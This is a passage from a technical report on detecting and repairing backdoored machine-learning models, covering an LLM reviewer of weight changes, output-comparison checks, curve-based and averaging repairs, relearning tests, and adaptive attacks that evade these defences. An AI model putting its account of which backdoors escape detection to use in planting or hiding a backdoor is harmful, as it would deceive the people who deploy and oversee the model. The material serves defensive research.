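- The second table covers the feed-forward block in the last layer. The script takes 115 tokens from the answers to six example tasks and feeds each one's internal representation to the old and new versions of the block. It then lists the five tokens whose scores rise most.

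Both tables also show how many clean fine-tunes have the same feature. One backdoored model's page showed that the change in weights raised "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. The page cannot show the trigger because the script never tests the tokens in a context.

Bulut gave the page, the brief and the six tasks to GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, and asked for the probability that the update did something relevant to security outside the brief. A probability above 50% counted as a flag. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%, with a 95% upper limit of 4.07%). It flagged 15 of 16 backdoored models when 22% of the examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were.

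The reviewer's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. When Bulut removed those rows, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models, but it still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows instead. A large language model may not be necessary, though. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses caught 40 of the 47, with 26 false alarms among the 320 clean models. Across all the main tests, the reviewer's advantage over the script was not statistically significant.

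The method worked less well on backdoors it was not designed for. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected to another new ending, but only 6 of 15 that added a second request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another language model proposed two further kinds of harmful rule, and the reviewer flagged only 2 of the 16 models that had them. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

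### Running the model found more

Bulut's method flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The second table was empty because these adapters changed only the attention matrices. The first table included a form of "invalid" for only seven adapters, and the reviewer did not act on it.

For comparison, Bulut tried a check that takes little compute. It runs both models on the six example tasks and their correct answers, without the trigger. At each position in an answer, it records the tokens that are at least twice as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the base model. The same reviewer then reads a page of these tokens.

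| Evidence given to the reviewer | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Change in outputs | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

The difference on full fine-tunes could be chance (p = 0.07), but the difference on adapters is far too large to be. The output check also gave few false alarms. It flagged 1 of 160 separately trained clean models and 1 of 48 clean adapters.

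The output check worked because the backdoor changed the model's probabilities even without the trigger. The fine-tuned model still wrote the correct address, but it gave "invalid" a higher probability than the base model did. A test that looked only at the finished answers would have missed this. The publisher could make the same comparison on geography questions, but an attacker who expected it could try to train the model to hide the difference, and Bulut did not test that.

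Lelle also found that a detector that runs the model was more dependable. It adds varied phrases to inputs and checks whether any of them sharply change the answers. With a threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it correctly classified all the adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter model and on Llama. This was a small check, with only one clean adapter on each. The detector also missed some weak backdoors when none of its phrases resembled the trigger.

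### Changed, where, and for what purpose?

The publisher has the base model, so it can use subtraction to tell whether someone changed the model and which weights they changed. These questions are easy to confuse with whether the change was malicious.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need the base model. It trains networks that take another model's weights as input, in the form of a graph with neurons as points and weights as the connections between them, so that reordering the neurons does not affect the result. The paper tests this on 4,000 small language models trained on Shakespeare, half of which were then fine-tuned on Wikipedia with LoRA. The best version identified the fine-tuned models with 86% accuracy, and another version labelled individual weights as changed or unchanged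 with 95% accuracy. Networks that took the weights as a plain list did no better than guessing at identifying the fine-tuned models.

These models had only 3 to 5 million weights, and none was poisoned. The metanetworks detect fine-tuning, which the publisher already knows about because it ordered the fine-tuning.

Finding where the weights changed does not necessarily locate the backdoor either. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its base value, and the ASR was still 0.97. In Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model, poisoning increased the weight changes most in one group of feed-forward matrices, but replacing the outputs of a different group with those from a clean adapter weakened the backdoor more, reducing the ASR from 73% to 3%.

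Whether a change is malicious depends on what the team ordered, which can't be read from the weights. When Bulut's brief allowed requests to be redirected to ".invalid", the reviewer flagged only 1 of the same 47 models, although their weights had not changed.

If the publisher is worried about a particular kind of harm, it can train examples of that harm for comparison. Bao and colleagues do this in a method called TRACE. They average the weight changes of models trained only on harmful compliance to get a reference μ_C, and those of harmless fine-tunes to get μ_N. Then they find the non-negative mixture of the two that comes closest to the suspect's change, and compute the harmful share:

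ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, and s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

In the most telling comparison, both models in each pair were trained on the same harmful requests, but one learned to comply and the other to refuse. The score separated them with an AUROC of 0.99, so it reflected what the models had learned to do and not just the topic. The publisher would need to know the harm in advance to build such reference models. Bulut reports that TRACE needed backdoored reference models to detect triggers, and even then reached only 0.72.

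### What a flag is worth

Suppose again that 1 supplied model in 100 is poisoned, this time with a backdoor like Bulut's, and that the reviewer performs as it did on full fine-tunes, flagging 40/47 of poisoned models and 7/320 of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, one would expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 217 | 9,683 | 9,900 |

The probability that a flagged model is poisoned is 85 / (85 + 217), or about 28%. If the actual false-positive rate were 4.07%, its upper limit, the probability would be 17%. For an unflagged model, the probability of poisoning falls from 1% to about 0.15%.

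These figures are useful only if the attacker chose the kind of backdoor the page was designed to show. If the detection rate were 2 in 16, as it was for the harmful rules that another language model proposed, a flag would raise the probability of poisoning to just 5.5%, and no flag would lower it only to 0.9%. If a LoRA adapter weren't flagged, the publisher would learn almost nothing, because the reviewer flagged none of the backdoored adapters.

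Repeating the review would not help much, because all 31 pages that Bulut had reviewed twice received the same verdict both times. But a flag comes with a description of the suspected change, which the publisher can check by running the model. With the output check alone, the same calculation gives a 61% chance that a flagged full fine-tune is poisoned. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on one false alarm among 160 clean models. If the false-alarm rate were 2.9%, its 95% upper limit, the chance would be 25%.

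## Can a path through weight space repair a poisoned model?

A path through weight space can lead from a poisoned model to one that ignores a known trigger and is still accurate on clean data. Success depends on the attack, the architecture and the model at the other end of the path. The defender usually needs the trigger to check whether the repair worked.

### Repair along a curve

Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, for a user with a small amount of trusted data:

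1. Take two models, A and B, that may both be poisoned. If there is only one, fine-tune it on the clean data and use the result as B.
2. Fit a quadratic Bezier curve between them on the clean data. This training changes only the bend, C, and leaves A and B as they are.
3. Discard both endpoints and keep a model from inside the curve.

The model they kept was often close to one end of the curve. At t = 0.1, the model is 0.81A + 0.18C + 0.01B, so it is mostly A, the first poisoned model.

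The main experiments used two VGG classifiers trained on the same poisoned version of CIFAR-10, in which 10% of the training images had a white block in the corner as the trigger and carried the attacker's label. They also used two ResNet classifiers trained in the same way on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The table compares the curve, at t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 for SVHN, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images.

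| Dataset and number of clean images | Curve: clean accuracy | Curve: ASR | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN, 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |
| SVHN, 50 | 82% | 16% | 76% | 60% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did, but the model from the curve had higher clean accuracy. On SVHN with 250 images, the two repaired models had the same clean accuracy but very different attack success rates (ASRs). A defender without the trigger would have had no reason to prefer either model.

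Fine-tuning sometimes gave higher clean accuracy than the curve. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 250 clean images, fine-tuning gave 83% clean accuracy and an ASR of 20%, while the curve gave 77% and 2.3%. The chosen model's position on the curve also varied, from t = 0.1 to t = 0.7. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, most models between 0.1 and 0.9 resisted the trigger, so the choice was easy. In general, a defender who cannot measure the ASR has to rely on settings that worked against other attacks.

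### Why the trigger response might disappear

Whether a path removes a backdoor depends on its direction as well as how far it moves the weights. Zhao and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently large change would work by making 1,000 noisy copies of a poisoned model, with the noise scaled to the difference between the path's two endpoints. The copies had poor accuracy on clean inputs but still tended to respond to the trigger.

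Their own explanation uses input gradients, which describe how the loss changes when the pixels of an image change slightly. Near an image xᵢ, the loss of the model at position t is approximately

L(x) ≈ L(xᵢ) + ∇L(xᵢ)ᵀ(x − xᵢ).

If two models have the same loss and similar gradients at an image xᵢ, they should respond similarly to images like xᵢ. The gradients of models on the curve were closer to those of the poisoned endpoints on clean images than on triggered ones. This is consistent with the models on the curve keeping the endpoints' clean behaviour and losing their response to the trigger.

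This argument describes the repair more than it explains it. It assumes that the loss at xᵢ stays constant along the curve, which is reasonable for clean images, but a successful repair must change the loss on triggered ones. A simpler explanation is that training on clean images preserves clean accuracy but neither preserves nor directly removes the trigger response. The outcome may therefore depend on how much the backdoor and the clean task rely on the same weights.

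The publisher has only one suspect model, so the second endpoint would have to be a fine-tuned copy of it. In Zhao and colleagues' example of this case, the copy no longer responded to the trigger after fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images. When they fitted the curve with 250 images, the trigger had stopped working by t = 0.25, but clean accuracy there was lower than at the fine-tuned end, so the defender could have just kept the fine-tuned model.

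### Attacks that survive the curve

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects this repair. The attacker fits a curve on poisoned data, adjusting the endpoints too, until every model on the curve has the backdoor, then releases only the endpoints. The defender fits a new curve between them on clean data. With 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.27 had 90% clean accuracy and an ASR of 3.8%. The attack did shrink the safe part of the curve to roughly the middle half. Fine-tuning alone again did almost as well, with 88% clean accuracy and an ASR of 4.1%, so this attack was not a very demanding test.

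Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, tested the curve repair on a harder case, CIFAR-10 models with triggers that differ from one image to the next. The backdoor error (1 minus the ASR) stayed close to the clean error all along the curve, with a maximum gap of 20 percentage points, so no model on the curve was both accurate and safe. For example, a model that classified 90% of clean images correctly would have had an ASR of at least 70%.

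Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* that the repair also failed against many other attacks, including some with a fixed trigger. They connected a poisoned model to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself. When both models lie in the same basin on triggered data, a curve between them can stay in that basin, in which case every model along it keeps the backdoor.

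The result also depended on the architecture. Against input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10, the curve repair left an ASR of 95.5% in a PreActResNet18 classifier, 5.4% in a VGG19 and 1.4% in an InceptionV3. A defender therefore cannot assume a repair that worked on one architecture will work on another.

### Moving a copy into another basin

Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), the method that Peng, Yang and colleagues propose, uses weight symmetry to place the second endpoint in a different basin. The defender needs a small set of clean data and repeats these steps for three rounds:

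1. Copy the poisoned model and reorder the neurons in each layer of the copy, so that their activations match the original's as badly as possible. The copy still computes the same function, including the backdoor.
2. Fit a Bezier curve between the original and the copy on clean data, and take the model at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that model's neurons to match the original's as closely as possible.
4. Fit a second curve between the original and this realigned model, again on clean data, and take the model at t = 0.4. Fine-tune it slightly before the next round.

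Linearly interpolating between the original and the scrambled copy would combine each neuron with an unrelated one, which should damage both clean and triggered behaviour. Fitting the curve's bend on clean data restores much of the clean behaviour but leaves the triggered behaviour damaged. The second curve recovers more of the lost accuracy.

The paper supports the method with a theorem about upper limits on the loss. Let Â be the copy whose neurons best match those of the original, A, and let A′ be the copy whose neurons match worst. For the average loss along the curve from A to each copy, the theorem gives limits U that satisfy

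U(A, Â) ≤ U(A, A′).

It assumes a feedforward network, and an activation function and loss that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. It also assumes that the bends of the two curves are equally large in every layer.

Like the sharpness theorem of Karim and colleagues, this theorem compares only upper limits on the loss, so it does not prove the abstract's claim that TSC amplifies the loss on poisoned samples. The limit also rises for clean data, as the paper acknowledges, so the theorem cannot explain why TSC damages the backdoor more than the clean task. Finally, the defender chooses the reordering using clean images, and the worst match on those may not be the worst on triggered images.

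The experiments are much stronger evidence. The table gives results for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned and a clean dataset 5% the size of the training set.

| Attack | ASR before repair | ASR after one curve | ASR after TSC | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Blend | 99.6% | 99.0% | 10.5% | 93.7% | 90.1% |
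| SSBA (a faint trigger that varies with the image) | 94.9% | 92.1% | 2.2% | 93.3% | 89.4% |
| Input-aware | 90.2% | 95.5% | 5.1% | 91.5% | 90.4% |

Peng, Yang and colleagues count a repair as successful if the attack success rate is below 15%, and TSC met this standard against every attack they tested on three image datasets. Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet100, a harder dataset, typically from about 84% to between 76% and 80%.

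TSC also worked on image encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers for other models to use. A poisoned CLIP encoder had an ASR of 99.9% when used to classify everyday objects. The single curve left this almost unchanged, while TSC lowered it to 0.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.3%. The defence used about 120,000 captioned images, so not every experiment was limited to a small amount of clean data.

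An adaptive attack, meant for an attacker who knows about TSC, trained the poisoned model, its reordered copy and the curve between them together on poisoned data. The backdoor persisted along that whole curve, but the defender's curve took a different route. For eight attacks adapted this way on CIFAR-10, the ASR after TSC was between 1.6% and 7.3%. This is a fairer test than using an ordinary poisoned model, although the attacker prepared only for the first curve, not all three rounds.

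The number of rounds matters too, since one round at t = 0.4 was not enough. The recommended settings come from experiments where the researchers had the triggers and could see how the ASR changed. They advise cautious defenders to use more rounds or a larger t, which lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

### Repair by averaging

A defender with other fine-tunes of the same base model may not need a fitted curve. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, simply averaged the weights of n models:

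W = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n.

This uses the low loss barriers between models fine-tuned from the same base. The models need the same architecture and kind of output, but the defender doesn't need to know which are poisoned.

Most of the tests used BERT classifiers trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The five attacks inserted rare words or a whole sentence, changed the grammar, or substituted particular words. Before model averaging, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 95.0%.

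| Models averaged | ASR across the five attacks |
|---|---|
| One poisoned and one clean | 35–66% |
| Five poisoned in different ways | 4–49% |
| The same five and one clean | 4–48% |
| No averaging, one clean model | 4–41% |

Averaging five poisoned models repaired them better than averaging any one of them with a clean model, and clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. Arora and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since each backdoor is in only one model but all five have learned the clean task. By the same reasoning, averaging would not help if every model had the same backdoor, as could happen if all the suppliers used the same poisoned dataset.

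How well averaging works depends on which models are combined. Averaging with one clean model trained on IMDB film reviews left the attack success rate (ASR) of the rare-word attack at 99.5%, but adding clean models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews lowered it to 13.1%. Averaging a poisoned model trained for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three also left a high ASR, 67.3%. In larger models fine-tuned with LoRA, averaging lowered the ASR of the rare-word attack from nearly 100% to 7% for Llama2-7B and 5% for Mistral-7B.

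### Why mixing weights can mix behaviour

Cross-task linearity offers a more precise account of dilution. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared the internal features of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, where a feature is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input. For two such models, A and B, they found at each layer that

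f((1 − α)A + αB) ≈ (1 − α)f(A) + αf(B).

Mixing the weights has nearly the same effect as mixing the features. They checked both the direction and the length of the features in image and text models. The relation held even when the models had learned different tasks and their losses were too unequal for ordinary linear mode connectivity. It became more accurate with longer pretraining, but the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

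Suppose, as an invented example, that on an input containing a backdoor trigger, a poisoned model scores the attacker's label 6 points above the correct one, and a clean model scores it 4 points below. If the outputs mix linearly, averaging the two models leaves the attacker's label 1 point ahead, so the attack still works. Averaging the poisoned model with two clean ones gives (6 − 4 − 4) / 3, or about −0.7, so the attack fails. If longer training had raised the 6-point lead to 10, the attack would survive both averages. This matches the pattern Arora and colleagues found, although they did not test this explanation.

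The approximation gets worse as the models move apart. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, prove that the error is at most

α(1 − α)λ‖A − B‖² / 2,

where λ limits how sharply the features curve along the path. At the midpoint this is λ‖A − B‖² / 8, the same form as the earlier limit on barrier height. Weight distance therefore helps to show whether two models are close enough for mixing to be predictable, provided that λ is known.

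### Merged models with a backdoor

Developers also merge models to combine several skills, and one poisoned model can affect the merged model. Zhu and colleagues merged CLIP models fine-tuned for six image tasks. One contributor had used an attack designed to survive merging. Merging did not dilute the attack enough to stop it, and the merged model had an ASR of 98.4% on the task the attacker was targeting.

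The repair trains one more model from the shared base and mixes it into the merged model. The defender does not have the trigger, so the method learns image changes that push the merged model's features away from normal and uses them as a substitute. It then trains the additional model to classify the changed images correctly. Cross-task linearity lets the defender mix the two models' features during this training instead of building and running a mixed model at each step.

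The repair lowered the ASR on the target task to 0.5%, while average clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.7%. Path-Aware Minimization, a repair method from Min and colleagues, lowered the ASR to 4.4% and clean accuracy to 46.7%. The new method also kept the ASR to 2.4% against an attacker who tried to entangle clean and backdoor features.

On the other five tasks, adding the trigger still changed between 3% and 20% of the repaired model's predictions. Against a second, LoRA-based attack, the ASR on the target task fell to 3.8%, but the trigger still changed an average of 27% of predictions on the other tasks. Some of these changes may be ordinary mistakes on altered images, since the measure counts any change of answer, but a defender who tested only the target task would have missed them.

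Other work also suggests that the order of merging and repair matters. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning after a merge reduced the ASR to below 25%, while some other repairs left it above 80%, and recommends checking models before and after merging. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), which studies image generators, lists earlier research on backdoors that emerge only after a merge, so testing each component separately is not enough to show that the combined model is clean.

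### What the scores can verify

The user would not have known from clean accuracy that a repair was necessary. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned CIFAR-10 classifiers misclassified 15% and 13% of clean images, compared with 12% for untampered classifiers. On SVHN, the error rates were 5.4% and 7.7%, compared with 4%. Different training recipes could easily cause gaps of this size, yet all four poisoned models had an ASR of at least 98%.

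A low ASR after a repair is direct evidence about the trigger tested. If the publisher discovers "Quartz ledger:" and repairs the model, it can add the phrase to several hundred questions that suggest wrong answers and count how often the model agrees. This test doesn't measure how the model responds to a second phrase that the supplier may have planted.

If the publisher has a clean reference model, it should also compare the repaired model's ASR with the clean model's on the same triggered inputs. Triggers that alter the wording of a review can mislead even a clean model, and the clean BERT model that Arora and colleagues tested had an ASR of 41.4% on one attack. After averaging, the ASR on that attack was 47.5%. This would look like a failure without the clean model's score, which is only about 6 points lower. After TSC, the ASR on the Blend attack was 10.5%, which counts as a success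 under the 15% rule, although the trigger still worked on about one image in ten. Even a score that matches the clean model's doesn't show that the repair will last, because some backdoors return after a little further training.

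## Does separation from the poisoned model prove that a backdoor is gone?

Separation from the poisoned model does not prove that a backdoor is gone. In the main experiments, all the repaired models had what the researchers called a barrier between them and the backdoored model, but the backdoor returned in most of them after brief further training. The shape of the path between the two models was more informative than the presence of a barrier. Experiments with other repairs suggest that the direction in which a repair moves the weights matters more than how far.

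### Testing whether a repair lasts

Min and colleagues used the *BackdoorBench* code to plant backdoors in image classifiers with the BadNets, Blend, SSBA and LC attacks. In LC, the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal them. In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

They then repaired each model with five methods that do not need the true trigger. ANP prunes the model, while I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune it on clean data with extra training objectives. BTI-DBF works from a reconstructed trigger.

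For comparison, Min and colleagues also used an ideal repair called exact purification. They added the true trigger to 10% of the clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs. A real defender could do this only after finding the trigger.

In the relearning test, each repaired model trained for five more epochs on 1,000 images, of which at most ten had the trigger and the attacker's label. The rest were ordinary images that kept clean accuracy from falling. The reasoning is that ten triggered images should be too few to teach a clean model the backdoor, so its rapid return suggests that the repair did not fully remove it.

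The table averages the results for the four attacks on ResNet-18.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR before relearning (%) | ASR after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 95.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 93.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 93.7 | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 93.1 | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 93.1 | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 94.0 | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6 | 1.5 | 92.1 |

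FST looked like the best repair before relearning. Its ASR was about the same as that of a model that had never been poisoned, and its clean accuracy was higher than that of exact purification. But after relearning, the backdoor worked on 94% of triggered images. Across the network architectures and poisoning rates in the main comparison, relearning raised the ASR by an average of about 82 percentage points for ANP and 85 for FST.

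The test is meaningful only if it is also run on a clean model. Min and colleagues note that ten triggered BadNets images would have significantly raised even a clean model's attack success rate, so they used fewer for that attack. On Blend, the clean model's rate rose from 0.9% to 8.1%, so a repaired model that reached 8% would have done no worse than a clean one.

Exact purification may also do more than remove the backdoor, because it trains the model to answer correctly when the trigger is present. This could explain why the purified model's average ASR after relearning was slightly lower than the clean model's. The result shows that a lasting repair is possible, but not that the repaired model is in the same state as one that was never poisoned.

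Models repaired with each of the ordinary methods quickly regained the backdoor on average, but there were exceptions. When only 1% of the training data was poisoned, the ANP model's ASR on Blend was still just 0.8% after relearning. DenseNet-161, a larger network, reached only 12% on LC after being repaired with FT-SAM and relearning.

The leftover traces can matter even if nobody retrains the model. Min and colleagues found that many purified models still responded to triggered images that had been specially altered, while clean models did not.

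### The path back to the poisoned model

To find out why exact purification lasted, Min and colleagues interpolated between the backdoored model (t = 0) and each purified model (t = 1). They tested the interpolated models on triggered images and plotted the backdoor error, which is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR).

All the purified models, including those that later failed the relearning test, had what the paper calls a significant error barrier on the path between them and the backdoored model. The paper concludes that backdoored and purified models lie in different basins. If so, leaving the backdoored model's basin does not prove that a repair will last.

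The paths differed in where the ASR rose. On the path from the exactly purified model to the backdoored one, the ASR stayed at or below 2% past the midpoint, and the backdoor returned only near the end. On the paths from the ordinary purified models, the ASR had passed 20% by the time the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of the mix. The ordinary purified models were closer to regaining the backdoor, although they looked equally safe at t = 1.

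Min and colleagues also interpolated between the exactly purified model and the others. The backdoor error stayed high all along these paths, and they concluded that the purified models share a basin. The superficially repaired models would therefore have passed another possible test of recovery, which is to check whether a repaired model has joined the basin of a model known to be safe.

"Basin" is also imprecise here. On triggered images with the attacker's labels, only the backdoored model had a low loss, so the purified models were on a high plateau. On clean images, there was almost no barrier between the backdoored and purified models.

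A defender therefore needs triggered inputs to draw an informative path. If the publisher had not discovered "Quartz ledger:", it would have to rely on a reconstructed trigger. A poor reconstruction could make the path suggest that the backdoor was gone even though the real trigger still worked.

### A barrier or just a slope?

Min and colleagues plot the backdoor error without giving a formula for barrier height. The choice of formula matters because, after a successful repair, the error has to rise from about 0 at the poisoned model to about 1 at the purified one. If the error never exceeds its value at the purified end, subtracting the average of the endpoint errors from the peak error gives a barrier of almost 0.5 for every successful repair, and subtracting the larger endpoint error gives zero. Of the three measures, only the height above the straight line between the endpoint errors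 depends on how the error changes along the path.

The next table compares three paths with endpoint errors of 0.01 and 0.99. The first path is invented, and its error rises linearly with t. The other two are approximations based on the results of Min and colleagues. The ordinary repair has an error of 0.80 at t = 0.5, and exact purification has an error of 0.98 at t = 0.2.

| Path | Above the average | Above the worse endpoint | Above the line |
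|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary repair | 0.5 | 0 | at least 0.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.5 | 0 | about 0.8 |

Under the average formula, a barrier between the backdoored and purified models shows little more than that the repair lowered the ASR, which the defender already knew. The height above the line separates the two repairs in this example and would be a more useful measure, but setting a cutoff between lasting and superficial repairs would require experiments on many models.

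The difference in shape may reflect how firmly each purified model rejects the attacker's label. Suppose that, on a triggered image, the backdoored model scores this label m₀ points above the correct one, and the purified model scores it m₁ points below. If mixing the weights mixes the scores in proportion, which is often roughly true of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, the attacker's label loses its lead at

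t = m₀ / (m₀ + m₁).

With m₀ = 5, this happens at t = 0.5 if m₁ = 5 and at t = 0.2 if m₁ = 20. Both purified models classify the image correctly, so the ASR does not distinguish them, but further training would have to undo a much larger margin in the one with m₁ = 20. The example also shows that the error can jump from 0 to 1 while the scores change steadily, with no hump in the landscape. Min and colleagues did not measure these margins, so this is only a possible explanation.

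The comparison used average curves for the different repairs, without calculating how well an individual model's path predicts its relearning score. Because it covered only a few repair methods, other differences between them could explain why the path and the relearning score varied together.

### Training against the path

The repair that Min and colleagues propose, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is better evidence because it deliberately changes the path. Unlike the repairs that select a model from the middle of a curve, PAM uses mixed models only to decide how to train the repaired one:

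1. Reconstruct triggered images with BTI-DBF, give them their correct labels and combine them with clean images.
2. Find the direction from the current weights, W, to the backdoored weights, W₀.
3. Take a temporary step of length ρ in that direction, and calculate the gradient of the loss there.
4. Apply this gradient to W, then repeat from step 2.

With learning rate η, each update is

W ← W − η∇L(W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖).

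The mixture in step 3 usually has a higher attack success rate than the current model, so its gradient contains a stronger correction. The repaired model has to perform well both at its current weights and after a step back towards the backdoored model.

In the main setting, PAM had an average ASR of 2.24% before relearning and 4.55% afterwards. Its clean accuracy before relearning was 92.7%, compared with 94.6% for the backdoored model. The path from the PAM model to the backdoored model also resembled the path from the exactly purified model. PAM did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where the ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48%. These figures, from the paper's own tables, contradict its statement that the average stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets.

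Changing the length of the temporary step, ρ, shows more directly how the path relates to relearning. These results are for the Blend attack:

| ρ | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR before relearning (%) | ASR after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 92.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Longer steps raised the error along the path and made the repair more durable, but slightly lowered clean accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still set the step length, ρ, by choosing the largest value that keeps clean accuracy above a chosen level, such as 92%.

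The direction of the step also mattered. When Min and colleagues combined the same reconstructed triggers with a method that makes the model robust to weight changes in general, the average ASR after relearning was about 97%. This is good evidence that the region between the purified and backdoored models deserves special attention. But PAM also trains the model harder against the reconstructed trigger, so the experiment does not prove that the shape of the path caused the improvement.

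### A harder test of the same repair

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PAM against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and got much worse results. The average ASR was 12.9% before relearning and 45.2% afterwards. Some of the attacks had not been tested on PAM before, including Refool, which uses a reflection as the trigger and whose ASR returned to 82.5%. The ASR for BadNets returned to 58.1%, compared with 3.9% in the original experiments. The paper nevertheless lists BadNets among the attacks that PAM resists well.

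Zhu, Wei and colleagues blame the trigger reconstruction, which works poorly when the features used by the backdoor and the clean task overlap. They also tried exact purification, which repairs the models with the true triggers. Relearning then raised the average ASR only from 0.4% to 10.0%, and on eight of the ten attacks the ASR stayed below 3%. But it rose from 2.6% to 70.8% on Refool and from 0% to 26.1% on ISSBA. Reconstruction therefore cannot be the only problem, since a backdoor can return even after exact purification.

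Comparing the models' internal activations was not a dependable substitute for relearning either. Zhu, Wei and colleagues used a score to estimate how strongly backdoor-related activations persist after repair. On the WaNet attack, their own method and an older one called SAU had almost identical scores (0.1764 and 0.1765), but after relearning the attack success rate was 12.8% for their method and 96.1% for SAU.

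### Moving as far away as possible

If ordinary repairs stay too close to the backdoored model, a defender could try to maximise the weight distance directly. Wei, Liu and Zha developed such a repair, D3, in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025).

They began by fine-tuning backdoored image classifiers on clean data. They then followed the straight line from the backdoored weights, θ₀, through the fine-tuned weights, θ₁, and on for the same distance again:

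θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀), for t from 0 to 2.

At each point they measured the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label and is low when the attack works. For three of the four attacks, this loss stayed flat and low from t = 0 to t = 1, so fine-tuning had improved the model on clean data without moving it out of the region where the backdoor worked. BadNets was the exception. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate fell, while the clean loss hardly changed.

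Wei and colleagues explain the rise with an approximation. If the backdoored model is at a low point of the backdoor loss, and d = θ₁ − θ₀ is the movement from fine-tuning, then

backdoor loss at t ≈ backdoor loss at 0 + ½t²dᵀHd,

where H describes the curvature of the backdoor loss. Going twice as far in the same direction makes the increase four times as large. The formula also shows why distance alone is not enough, because if the backdoor loss is flat in direction d, then dᵀHd is zero and a longer move does nothing, at least within the range of the approximation.

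D3 turns the idea into an optimisation problem:

maximise ‖θ − θ₀‖, subject to clean loss ≤ ε.

In practice, it replaces the limit with a penalty proportional to the amount by which the clean loss exceeds ε. To reduce overfitting to the small clean dataset, it measures distance only on selected weights, which in the experiments were those of the network's linear layers. It also controls the size of those weights, because multiplying the last layer by a constant would increase the distance without changing which class gets the highest score.

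The second safeguard changes what "distance" means. If the selected weights keep their original length r and turn through an angle φ, the distance moved is

r√(2 − 2 cos φ).

D3 can increase the distance it maximises only by further changing the direction of a few layers' weights. This distance is not the distance between the complete models.

Wei and colleagues tested D3 against seven attacks on PreActResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. D3 lowered the average attack success rate from 96.9% to 0.46%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 38.9%. Clean accuracy after D3 was 91.9%, slightly above the backdoored models' average.

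D3 also worked against an attacker who trained the model toward a flat region of the loss landscape to make the backdoor harder to remove. In the strongest version of this attack, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success rates of 71% for BadNets and 82% for Blend. D3 lowered them to 1.2% and 2.7%.

The settings matter, though. When the researchers quadrupled the usual penalty for clean loss, the Blend attack still worked on 23% of triggered images, even though clean accuracy rose slightly.

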